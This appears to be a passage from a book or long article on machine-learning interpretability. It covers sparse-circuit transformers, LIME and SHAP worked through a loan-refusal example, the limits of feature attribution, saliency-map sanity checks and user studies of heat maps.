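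OpenAI researchers have tried to make the calculation itself readable. In an ordinary language model, each neuron, or node, connects to thousands of others and seems to have many unrelated functions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which removes the corresponding connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

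Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained is called a circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

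The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers disabled the rest of the model, and the model failed when they disabled only the circuit.

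Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket when it needed two. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description, because the researchers had not yet observed the mistake when they used the explanation to predict it.

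Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They do not expect to train a leading model this way. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, even though the team had chosen circuits that looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

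Some of that work may become easier to automate. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested weights one at a time and found that a substantial share of the non-zero ones could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. But someone who understood each weight would still have to work out what thousands of them do together.

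## LIME and SHAP: explaining one loan refusal after the fact

Guide Labs and OpenAI made language models more readable by training new ones. A lender that already relies on an accurate black box may not want to replace it, and a lender that buys its scores from another company may be unable to. Either lender needs a post-hoc explanation for a customer it turns down. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known ways to produce one, are both model-agnostic feature attribution methods.

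### One refused applicant

Suppose a lender's model scores every applicant from 0 to 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. The model has only two features, so a reader can check each step by hand. The table shows the model's score for each group and how many of the last 100 applicants were in that group.

| Income | Debt | Past applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 40 | 0.10 |
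| Low | Low | 10 | 0.70 |
| High | High | 10 | 0.50 |
| High | Low | 40 | 0.85 |

The refused applicant has a low income and high debt, and scored 0.10. Anyone who could see this table would need no further explanation. A real model may have dozens of features and too many possible cases to list, so LIME and SHAP reduce its behaviour to one number per feature.

### LIME: a small model fitted around one case

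LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based it on the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply near a single case. A LIME program has five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, changing some features at random and leaving the others alone.
2. Ask the model for its output on each copy.
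3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original case.
4. Fit a small linear model, the surrogate, to the weighted copies.
5. Read the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

A real run uses thousands of copies. With two yes-or-no features, only four different copies are possible, so we assume the program makes each equally often. Each feature that differs from the applicant's divides a copy's weight by four.

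| Copy of the applicant | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Income raised | 0.50 | 1/4 | 0.46 |
| Debt lowered | 0.70 | 1/4 | 0.66 |
| Both changed | 0.85 | 1/16 | 1.01 |

The surrogate that best fits these weighted scores is

g = 0.11 + 0.35 × (income raised) + 0.55 × (debt lowered)

where each bracket is 1 if the copy has that change and 0 if it doesn't. According to this explanation, debt matters more than income. The surrogate is fairly accurate for the applicant and for copies with one change. It gives an impossible score of 1.01 when both features change, because that copy had little weight in the fit.

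The general objective is to find the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box. L is the sum of the squared differences between f and g over all the copies, each weighted by π. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(-D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. Ω penalizes complexity. In their experiments, it ruled out any surrogate with more than a chosen number of features, such as ten.

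Whoever runs LIME has to choose σ, and the choice affects the coefficients. If all four copies had equal weight, the coefficients would be 0.275 and 0.475 instead of 0.35 and 0.55. With a very narrow neighbourhood, they would approach 0.40 and 0.60, the true effects of changing one feature at a time.

Ribeiro and colleagues also recognise that a linear surrogate may fit badly even close to the case if the model is highly nonlinear there. LIME can measure the fit on its altered copies of the case and report it, but it can't correct a poor choice of what to alter. For example, hiding patches of a photograph will not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is in every patch.

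To test LIME's faithfulness, its developers trained readable models that used at most ten words to judge whether a review was positive. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is encouraging, but such models are much simpler than the black boxes people usually want to explain.

### The wolf classifier

The image classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves, which Molnar uses as an example, comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues made it bad on purpose by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

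They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They answered again after seeing LIME explanations, which showed the patches of each photograph that contributed most to the prediction.

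| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped these students find a fault that most of them had missed. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The classifier was also bad, so the students were right to lose trust in it. The experiment can't show whether LIME helps people keep trusting a good model.

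Another experiment used two classifiers that labeled messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The first was right on 94.0% of test messages but only 57.3% of new websites. The second was right on 88.6% and 69.0%. LIME explanations showed that the first relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. People without machine learning expertise were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, whereas the test scores alone would have led them to the worse one.

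### SHAP: dividing the difference from the average

The 100 past applicants scored 0.50 on average, and the refused applicant scored 0.10. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides this difference of -0.40 between income and debt. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together.

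Suppose three men answer quiz questions and the group receives $1 for each right answer by its best player. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they win $5. The Shapley value splits this into $3, $2 and nothing. The second man gets a share because he would have earned $4 if the first had not played. Lundberg and Lee put this problem to 52 people, and the participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with competing methods.

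For the loan, the players are the applicant's features. A SHAP program begins with the average score and reveals the features one at a time. It needs four numbers:

- With nothing known about the applicant, the average score is 0.50.
- With only income known, it is 0.40.
- With only debt known, it is 0.30.
- With both known, it is 0.10.

How much each feature changes the score depends on which one the program reveals first, so it averages over both orders.

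| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 - 0.50 = -0.10 | 0.10 - 0.40 = -0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.10 - 0.30 = -0.20 | 0.30 - 0.50 = -0.20 |
| Average | -0.15 | -0.25 |

Income gets -0.15 and debt gets -0.25, which add up to the full drop of 0.40. The general formula for feature i is

φi = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M - |S| - 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) - v(S) ]

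M is the number of features, and S stands for each set of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the average score when only those features are known. The exclamation marks denote factorials, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is 1/2 for both sets, as in the table.

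Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula satisfies three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME does not guarantee the first condition, which is why its surrogate gave the applicant 0.11 instead of 0.10.

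The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, from 128 for seven features to more than a million for 20. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of sets. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate, but its weights force the surrogate to match the model exactly when all the features are known and when none are. In the loan example, the surrogate must give 0.50 with neither feature known and 0.10 with both known. The best fit then gives 0.35 with only income known and 0.25 with only debt known, each 0.05 below the model's output. Its coefficients are -0.15 for income and -0.25 for debt.

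### What it means not to know a feature

Most models can't produce a score if the debt field is empty. To calculate the score "knowing only income", the program has to fill in debts and average the results. The figure of 0.40 comes from using the debts of all 100 past applicants, half of whom had high debt:

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.40

But low-income applicants tended to have high debt, as 40 of the 50 did. If the program uses only their debts, the result is

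0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.22

By the same method, the score when only debt is known falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Income's attribution is now -0.18 and debt's is -0.22. The model, the applicant and the formula are the same, and the attributions still add up to -0.40.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the version of SHAP that ignores relationships between features interventional, and the version that accounts for them conditional. The difference is clearest when a model ignores a feature. Suppose another model used only debt, and gave 0.10 for high debt and 0.90 for low. For the same applicant, interventional SHAP gives 0 to income and -0.40 to debt. Conditional SHAP gives -0.12 to income and -0.28 to debt, because an applicant with a low income probably has high debt.

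*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the interventional version gives credit only to features the model uses, while the conditional version shares credit among correlated features. A medical researcher looking for risk factors may want the conditional version. The interventional version suits the refused applicant better because they are asking about the lender's model, and telling them that income lowered their score would be misleading if the model doesn't use income.

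The interventional version can query the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, where the model's output may be meaningless. The conditional version requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is difficult when there are many. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version, but then suggested simplifying the calculation by treating features as independent, which gives the interventional version. Two companies could therefore report different SHAP values for the same refusal, and a reader couldn't interpret either set without knowing how the company had filled in the missing features.

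### Can an explanation of a black box be faithful?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes can't be completely faithful. If an explanation matched everything the model computed, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader can't be sure which those are.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, it could help a linear surrogate approximate their nonlinear effects. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

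Her argument is strongest against surrogates offered as substitutes for the model. A narrower statement, such as "with a high income, this applicant would have scored 0.50", can be exactly true without replacing the model. The SHAP values of -0.15 and -0.25 are also exact, once someone has specified how to fill in missing features. But the applicant may take -0.15 to mean that their low income lowered their score by 0.15. They would then expect a high income to raise it from 0.10 to 0.25, which would still mean a refusal, when it would actually raise it to 0.50 and get them the loan. Calling the values a summary might make this mistake less likely.

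A faithful explanation isn't always useful, either. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a perfectly faithful explanation, such as "You were refused because your score was 0.10", may contain no information beyond the prediction.

A lender might also want to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that someone can make a biased model's LIME and SHAP explanations look innocent without making its predictions any less biased. A regulator who suspects discrimination therefore can't clear a model based on these explanations alone.

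### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which, according to one method, a bankruptcy had contributed to the denial, while according to another it had favored approval.

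The data scientists were concerned about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. They didn't expect the numbers themselves to match. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement and used them to compare six methods. Two of their datasets were tables, one with seven features from the COMPAS data and one with 20 features of 1,000 German loan applicants. Agreement was generally weaker on the loan data, possibly because more features allow more rankings. With a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

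LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose a score rises with age until 60 and then slowly declines. A 65-year-old may still score well above average because of their age, so SHAP gives age a positive value. But at 65, each additional year lowers the score, so LIME gives age a negative coefficient. Before treating a disagreement as an error, the reader has to check whether both methods were measuring the same thing.

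In practice, people rarely settle disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was an option. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when looking for a model's faults, because an explanation that reveals a strange shortcut will look wrong. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, only two said they would measure which explanation was more faithful.

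### Attributions and the effect of a change

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, without further assumptions, SHAP may do no better than random guessing at such predictions.

A SHAP value does not show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose a model uses only income, its average score is 0.50 and the applicant scores 0.10. SHAP gives income the whole difference, -0.40. An extra £1,000 of income could raise the applicant's score slightly in one such model and lower it in another. SHAP would still give income -0.40 in both, because with one feature the value depends only on the applicant's score and the average.

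The theorems extend this to models with many features and cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method bases each feature's attribution on that feature's function alone.

The proof makes two main assumptions. One is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and that the data used for the average include some values outside this neighbourhood. The other is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. It is then possible to choose any behaviour near the applicant and adjust the scores farther away until the attribution equals any chosen number. For any rule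 that tries to tell two behaviours apart from the attribution, the theorem gives

share of true negatives ≤ 1 - share of true positives

where each share is for the worst case among the possible models. A coin flip does equally well.

A worst-case theorem doesn't prove that SHAP fails on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For 20 cases per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether attributions could predict the effect on the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because it is designed to describe a model's behaviour near a case, but it also failed in many tests. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

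These results affect real uses of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A value near zero does not show this, because a feature can have a large effect near a particular case and still receive an attribution of zero.

Their alternative is to query the model repeatedly. For example, someone can resubmit the refused application with a higher income and see that the score rises to 0.50. A search over many features needs more queries. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether small changes to any of ten features matter. The search never reports an effect that isn't there and finds more than 90% of real effects, provided the model's output can't change faster than its inputs. The lender can easily run these queries, but the applicant can't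 unless the lender gives them access. What the lender must tell the applicant is partly a legal question.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It suggests assigning credit to groups of features. In the loan example, the explanation would be that income and debt together lowered the score by 0.40. This avoids dividing the 0.40 arbitrarily between them, but the applicant learns less about each one.

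### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Even if SHAP is a poor guide to small changes, it may capture much of how a model uses its features. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured this by trying to rebuild models from their explanations. This is an automated version of forward simulation, in which a program takes the person's place, using only the explanations.

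To rebuild a model from SHAP, a program calculates SHAP values for many training cases. For each feature, such as income, it groups the cases by their value and averages the feature's SHAP values in each group to draw a curve, which it doesn't tune to match the model. To predict a new case, it reads one number from each feature's curve and adds these numbers to the model's average output.

For the lender's 100 past applicants, the average SHAP value is -0.1375 for a low income and +0.1375 for a high one. It is -0.2375 for a high debt and +0.2375 for a low one. The rebuilt score for the refused applicant is therefore 0.50 - 0.1375 - 0.2375 = 0.125, close to the true score of 0.10.

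Selbæk and Hammer compared SHAP and LIME with partial dependence, which plots a model's average output when every case is given the same value of one feature. They used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic ones and four types of black-box model. They also proved that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model when the features are independent, meaning that knowing one provides no information about the others.

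The experimental results were consistent with this proof. They were measured in R², which is how much of the variation in the black box's outputs the rebuilt model reproduces. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. On the five synthetic datasets with independent features, partial dependence beat SHAP every time, but by an average of only 0.005. On the real datasets, where features depended on one another, SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 and led by an average of 0.096.

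The table shows the results on real data. The last column gives the AUC for predicting the actual outcome instead of the black box's output.

| Predictor | R² against the black box | AUC for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 1 | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the data | Not given | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the data | Not given | 0.883 |
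| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

LIME did badly partly because its standard settings shrink the coefficients. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled LIME's curves to fit the black box, its R² rose to 0.762, compared with 0.823 for SHAP after the same rescaling. They also compared interventional and conditional SHAP on tree-based models and found almost no difference in R², although the choice between them can still change the explanation of a single refusal.

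The model rebuilt from SHAP lost only 0.022 of the black box's AUC. Selbæk and Hammer take this as evidence against Rudin's position, since a lender could keep the more accurate black box and still convey nearly as much as an interpretable model would. This is a fair reply to the claim that post-hoc explanations are worthless. But the additive model did slightly better than the one rebuilt from SHAP, and its curves fully describe it. The SHAP curves leave out how the black box combines features, which may account for much of its extra accuracy.

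A good average fit can also hide mistakes about individuals. In the loan example, the model rebuilt from SHAP has an R² of about 0.98, but it scores applicants with a high income and high debt at 0.40, while the lender's model scores them at 0.50 and approves them. The rebuilt model therefore gets 10 of the 100 decisions wrong, the same proportion as in Rudin's argument.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also found that attributions contain real but incomplete information. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on housing data, using a rank-based measure of faithfulness on which random attributions score about 0. On wine data with 11 correlated chemical features, SHAP scored 0.29 and LIME 0.31. LIME scored slightly higher here but much lower in the rebuilding test, so which method is more faithful depends on the measure.

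### Quality scores that prefer damaged explanations

Researchers have many ways to test feature attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that removes the features with the largest attributions and records how far the model's output falls. Another checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. SHAP's formula guarantees that they do, so passing this test is no evidence that SHAP has divided the credit correctly.

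Selbæk and Hammer tested the measures by deliberately damaging explanations. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves, or shuffled each curve, matching its effects to the wrong feature values. A good measure should nearly always give the intact explanation the better score, while guessing would pick it half the time.

| Measure | Preferred the intact explanation | Preferred it to the shuffled one |
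|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding test | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

The middle column averages over all kinds of damage. Faithfulness correlation, which compares attributions with how the output changes when features are replaced, did about as well as the new test. Infidelity detected heavy noise but usually gave a shuffled explanation a better score than the real one. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects, and Selbæk and Hammer think infidelity responds largely to size.

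The damaged explanation usually scored better on sparseness and complexity. Both measures give better scores to attributions concentrated on a few features, and noise tends to inflate some features at random. In the loan example, an explanation that gave all of the -0.40 to debt would score better on both measures than the correct split of -0.15 and -0.25, but the applicant would not learn from it that a higher income would have got them the loan.

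## Heat maps: whether accurate highlighting helps people understand

Selbæk and Hammer's tests compare an explanation with the model, without needing anyone to read the explanation. Researchers judge most heat maps in a similar way. A heat map, or saliency map, shows a feature attribution for an image as colours on its pixels or regions. Experiments with people give only limited support to researchers' usual assumption that the more accurately a map highlights what the model used, the better people will understand the model.

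### Three ways to make a heat map

The simplest heat map uses gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the network's score for an answer, such as "dog", changes as that pixel changes. It is the same kind of number as the rates in the table for Sokol's formula. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made such maps in three steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and choose the score to explain.
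2. Work backwards through the network once to get the gradient of that score for every pixel.
3. Ignore the signs and colour each pixel by the size of its gradient. In a colour photograph, use the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue values.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss an important feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, which makes the input look irrelevant, even though changing the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

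Their method, integrated gradients, compares the photograph with a baseline, usually a black image. The program fades from the baseline to the photograph in small steps, calculates every pixel's gradient at each step, and averages the results:

attribution of a pixel = (its value - its baseline value) × its average gradient along the way

In the example, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

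Like SHAP values, these attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while an image with 10,000 pixels has far too many possible pixel orders for SHAP to consider. But the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is black, a completely black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, so the map can't highlight the blackest parts of a crow.

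Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, highlights regions instead of single pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. Each pattern detector in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid, perhaps 14 by 14 cells, showing where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM then has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the chosen score for every cell of every grid.
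2. Average the gradients in each grid to get that grid's weight.
3. For each position, multiply each grid's value by its weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero and stretch the result over the photograph.

Suppose one grid responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", and another responds to grass and has a weight of -0.2. A position with values of 0.8 for ears and 0.1 for grass gets 0.40 - 0.02 = 0.38, so it is highlighted. A position with 0.1 for ears and 0.9 for grass gets 0.05 - 0.18 = -0.13, which is set to zero. Real detectors aren't labeled, so the finished map shows where the evidence was but not which patterns provided it.

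In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the answer "cat" and the dog for "dog". An older method, guided backpropagation, discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps are sharper but look nearly the same for both answers. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps to get fine detail in the right region, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

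### Maps that barely depended on the network

A sharp heat map can look convincing without revealing anything about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explained the network should have changed. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did, even when all the weights were random.

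In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. A developer who used such a map to look for faults might be studying the outlines in the photograph and learning nothing about the network.

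Later work weakened the case against these methods. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the failures came from the choice of images. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the object, so accurate maps of the two would look alike. So they made images that each contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only one. Guided backpropagation correctly highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

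Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the opposite problem, that useless maps can pass the checks. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because two samples of noise have almost nothing in common. But a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the later layers are random. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so the lake should stay dark. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of photographs to see which parts affected the output, guided backpropagation matched the results better than plain gradients did.

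Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one of its original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing the test necessary but not sufficient. Passing may not even be necessary, since Yona and Greenfeld showed that a method can fail on one set of images and pass on another.

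### Predicting a simulated AI

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heat maps that match the model help people understand it. The study varied only the accuracy of the highlighting. It asked 200 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to predict whether an AI would label a curve "Class A" or "Class B".

They used curves because people can often guess how an AI will label a photograph by recognising what is in it, so a correct guess would be weak evidence that the explanation had helped. The curves were random wiggly lines with unlabelled axes, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Class A curves had an added peak, and Class B curves had an added valley. The added peak or valley took up 15% of the curve's length and could be anywhere along it. The random wiggles included peaks and valleys of similar size,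 so the added one was hard to find without help.

A heat map over the curve provided that help. Each participant saw maps at only one level of accuracy, with the highlighted region overlapping the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Baer and colleagues made the less accurate maps by shifting the highlighting left or right, so all the maps looked equally convincing. Even a perfect map showed only where to look, and the participant still had to notice whether the highlighted part was a peak or a valley and work out which label went with each.

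Participants first did 20 training trials, in which they predicted the label and then saw the AI's answer. They then did 20 test trials without seeing the answers, but still with the heat maps. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would score 50% on average. This is a forward simulation test, and its results were:

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
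|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

People who saw perfect maps did significantly better than those whose maps had 70% or 55% overlap. People whose maps had 85% overlap scored 6.6 points lower than those with perfect maps, but this comparison was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data are compatible with a serious loss or with none.

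Baer and colleagues found no significant drop in performance when overlap fell from 70% to 55%, and they ruled out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a sign of a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But people with 70% overlap were only 4.4 points above chance, so they could not have lost another 10 points without doing worse than guessing. The drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar in size. A steady decline that stops at chance would fit the averages about as well as a threshold.

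Participants gained very little from heat maps with 70% overlap, even though most of the highlighting was in the right place.

### What the averages hide

People who saw perfect maps averaged 69% correct, but few scored close to that. Many were near chance, while 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. Among people who saw maps with 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

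Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed with perfect maps. One clue is that 23 participants across the four groups described only the heat map when asked what pattern the AI used. One answered that the AI "focused on the hot areas". These people may never have looked at the shape of the curve under the highlighting.

Only 14 of the 51 people with perfect maps named the right pattern, peaks and valleys. Most of the others named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. People can apparently learn to predict a model's outputs without being able to explain them, although some participants may have known the pattern and struggled to put it into words. Requiring people to name the pattern as well as predict well would reduce the number counted as understanding the AI from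 23 to 12.

Participants also rated the explanations. In the group with perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% agreed, even though their performance was close to chance. The ratings correlated with performance at 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with perfect maps, but the correlations were mostly near zero in the other groups.

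Even with perfect maps, the ratings were little help in identifying who had failed to learn. Among people who got fewer than 16 test trials right, the correlations ranged from -0.15 to 0.10. These subgroups were small, so the figures are imprecise. But they are a reason to be wary of asking users whether an explanation helped, because the people it didn't help may not know.

### What the simulated AI leaves out

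Baer and colleagues labelled the curves by a fixed rule instead of using a real model, so they knew exactly which region was responsible and could control the overlap. With a real network, researchers can only estimate an explanation's faithfulness, and an overlap of 85% may not correspond to a faithfulness score of 0.85.

The errors were also artificially neat. A real heat map might highlight the right region plus scattered irrelevant spots, which could make it easier or harder to use than one shifted sideways. Since every participant saw a heat map, the experiment can't show whether a map with 55% overlap is better or worse than no map.

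The study used only one simple task, with a rule that people could learn in a few minutes. The participants were online workers whose effort the researchers couldn't fully check, and half of them finished in about 12 minutes or less. An engineer who reads sensor curves every day might have done much better with the same maps. The results are good evidence that accurate highlighting isn't enough for everyone, but the exact percentages probably apply only to this task.

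### Wolves, leaves and foxes

An earlier study used real networks and photographs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and tested six kinds of heat map on three tasks:

- In the first, a network told wolves from huskies by their backgrounds, like the one in the LIME experiment, and people could benefit by discovering this.
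- In the second, a network told apart two families of leaves that most people can't distinguish.
- In the third, a network often confused two species of fox, and people had to learn when it would go wrong.

Participants studied 15 photographs with the network's answers, and after every five they predicted its answers for seven new ones. Unlike Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues removed the heat maps during the tests, so people had to apply what they had learned to new photographs. They also chose photographs of wolves and foxes so that the network was wrong half the time, which meant that someone who only recognised the animal would predict the network's answers no better than chance.

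The usefulness score is the accuracy of people trained with heat maps divided by the accuracy of people trained without them. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

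Grad-CAM helped most with the wolves. In the last test, people who had trained with it predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, while those who had trained without maps predicted 62.9%. The plain gradient did not help significantly with the wolves but was among the best methods for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The last row shows that the benefit didn't come just from looking at something colourful.

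Colin and colleagues then checked whether faithfulness scores could have predicted these results. They measured faithfulness with the common removal test, which here deletes the pixels a map ranks highest. Methods with better faithfulness scores were not more useful. For the wolves and the leaves, some of the least useful methods had the best scores.

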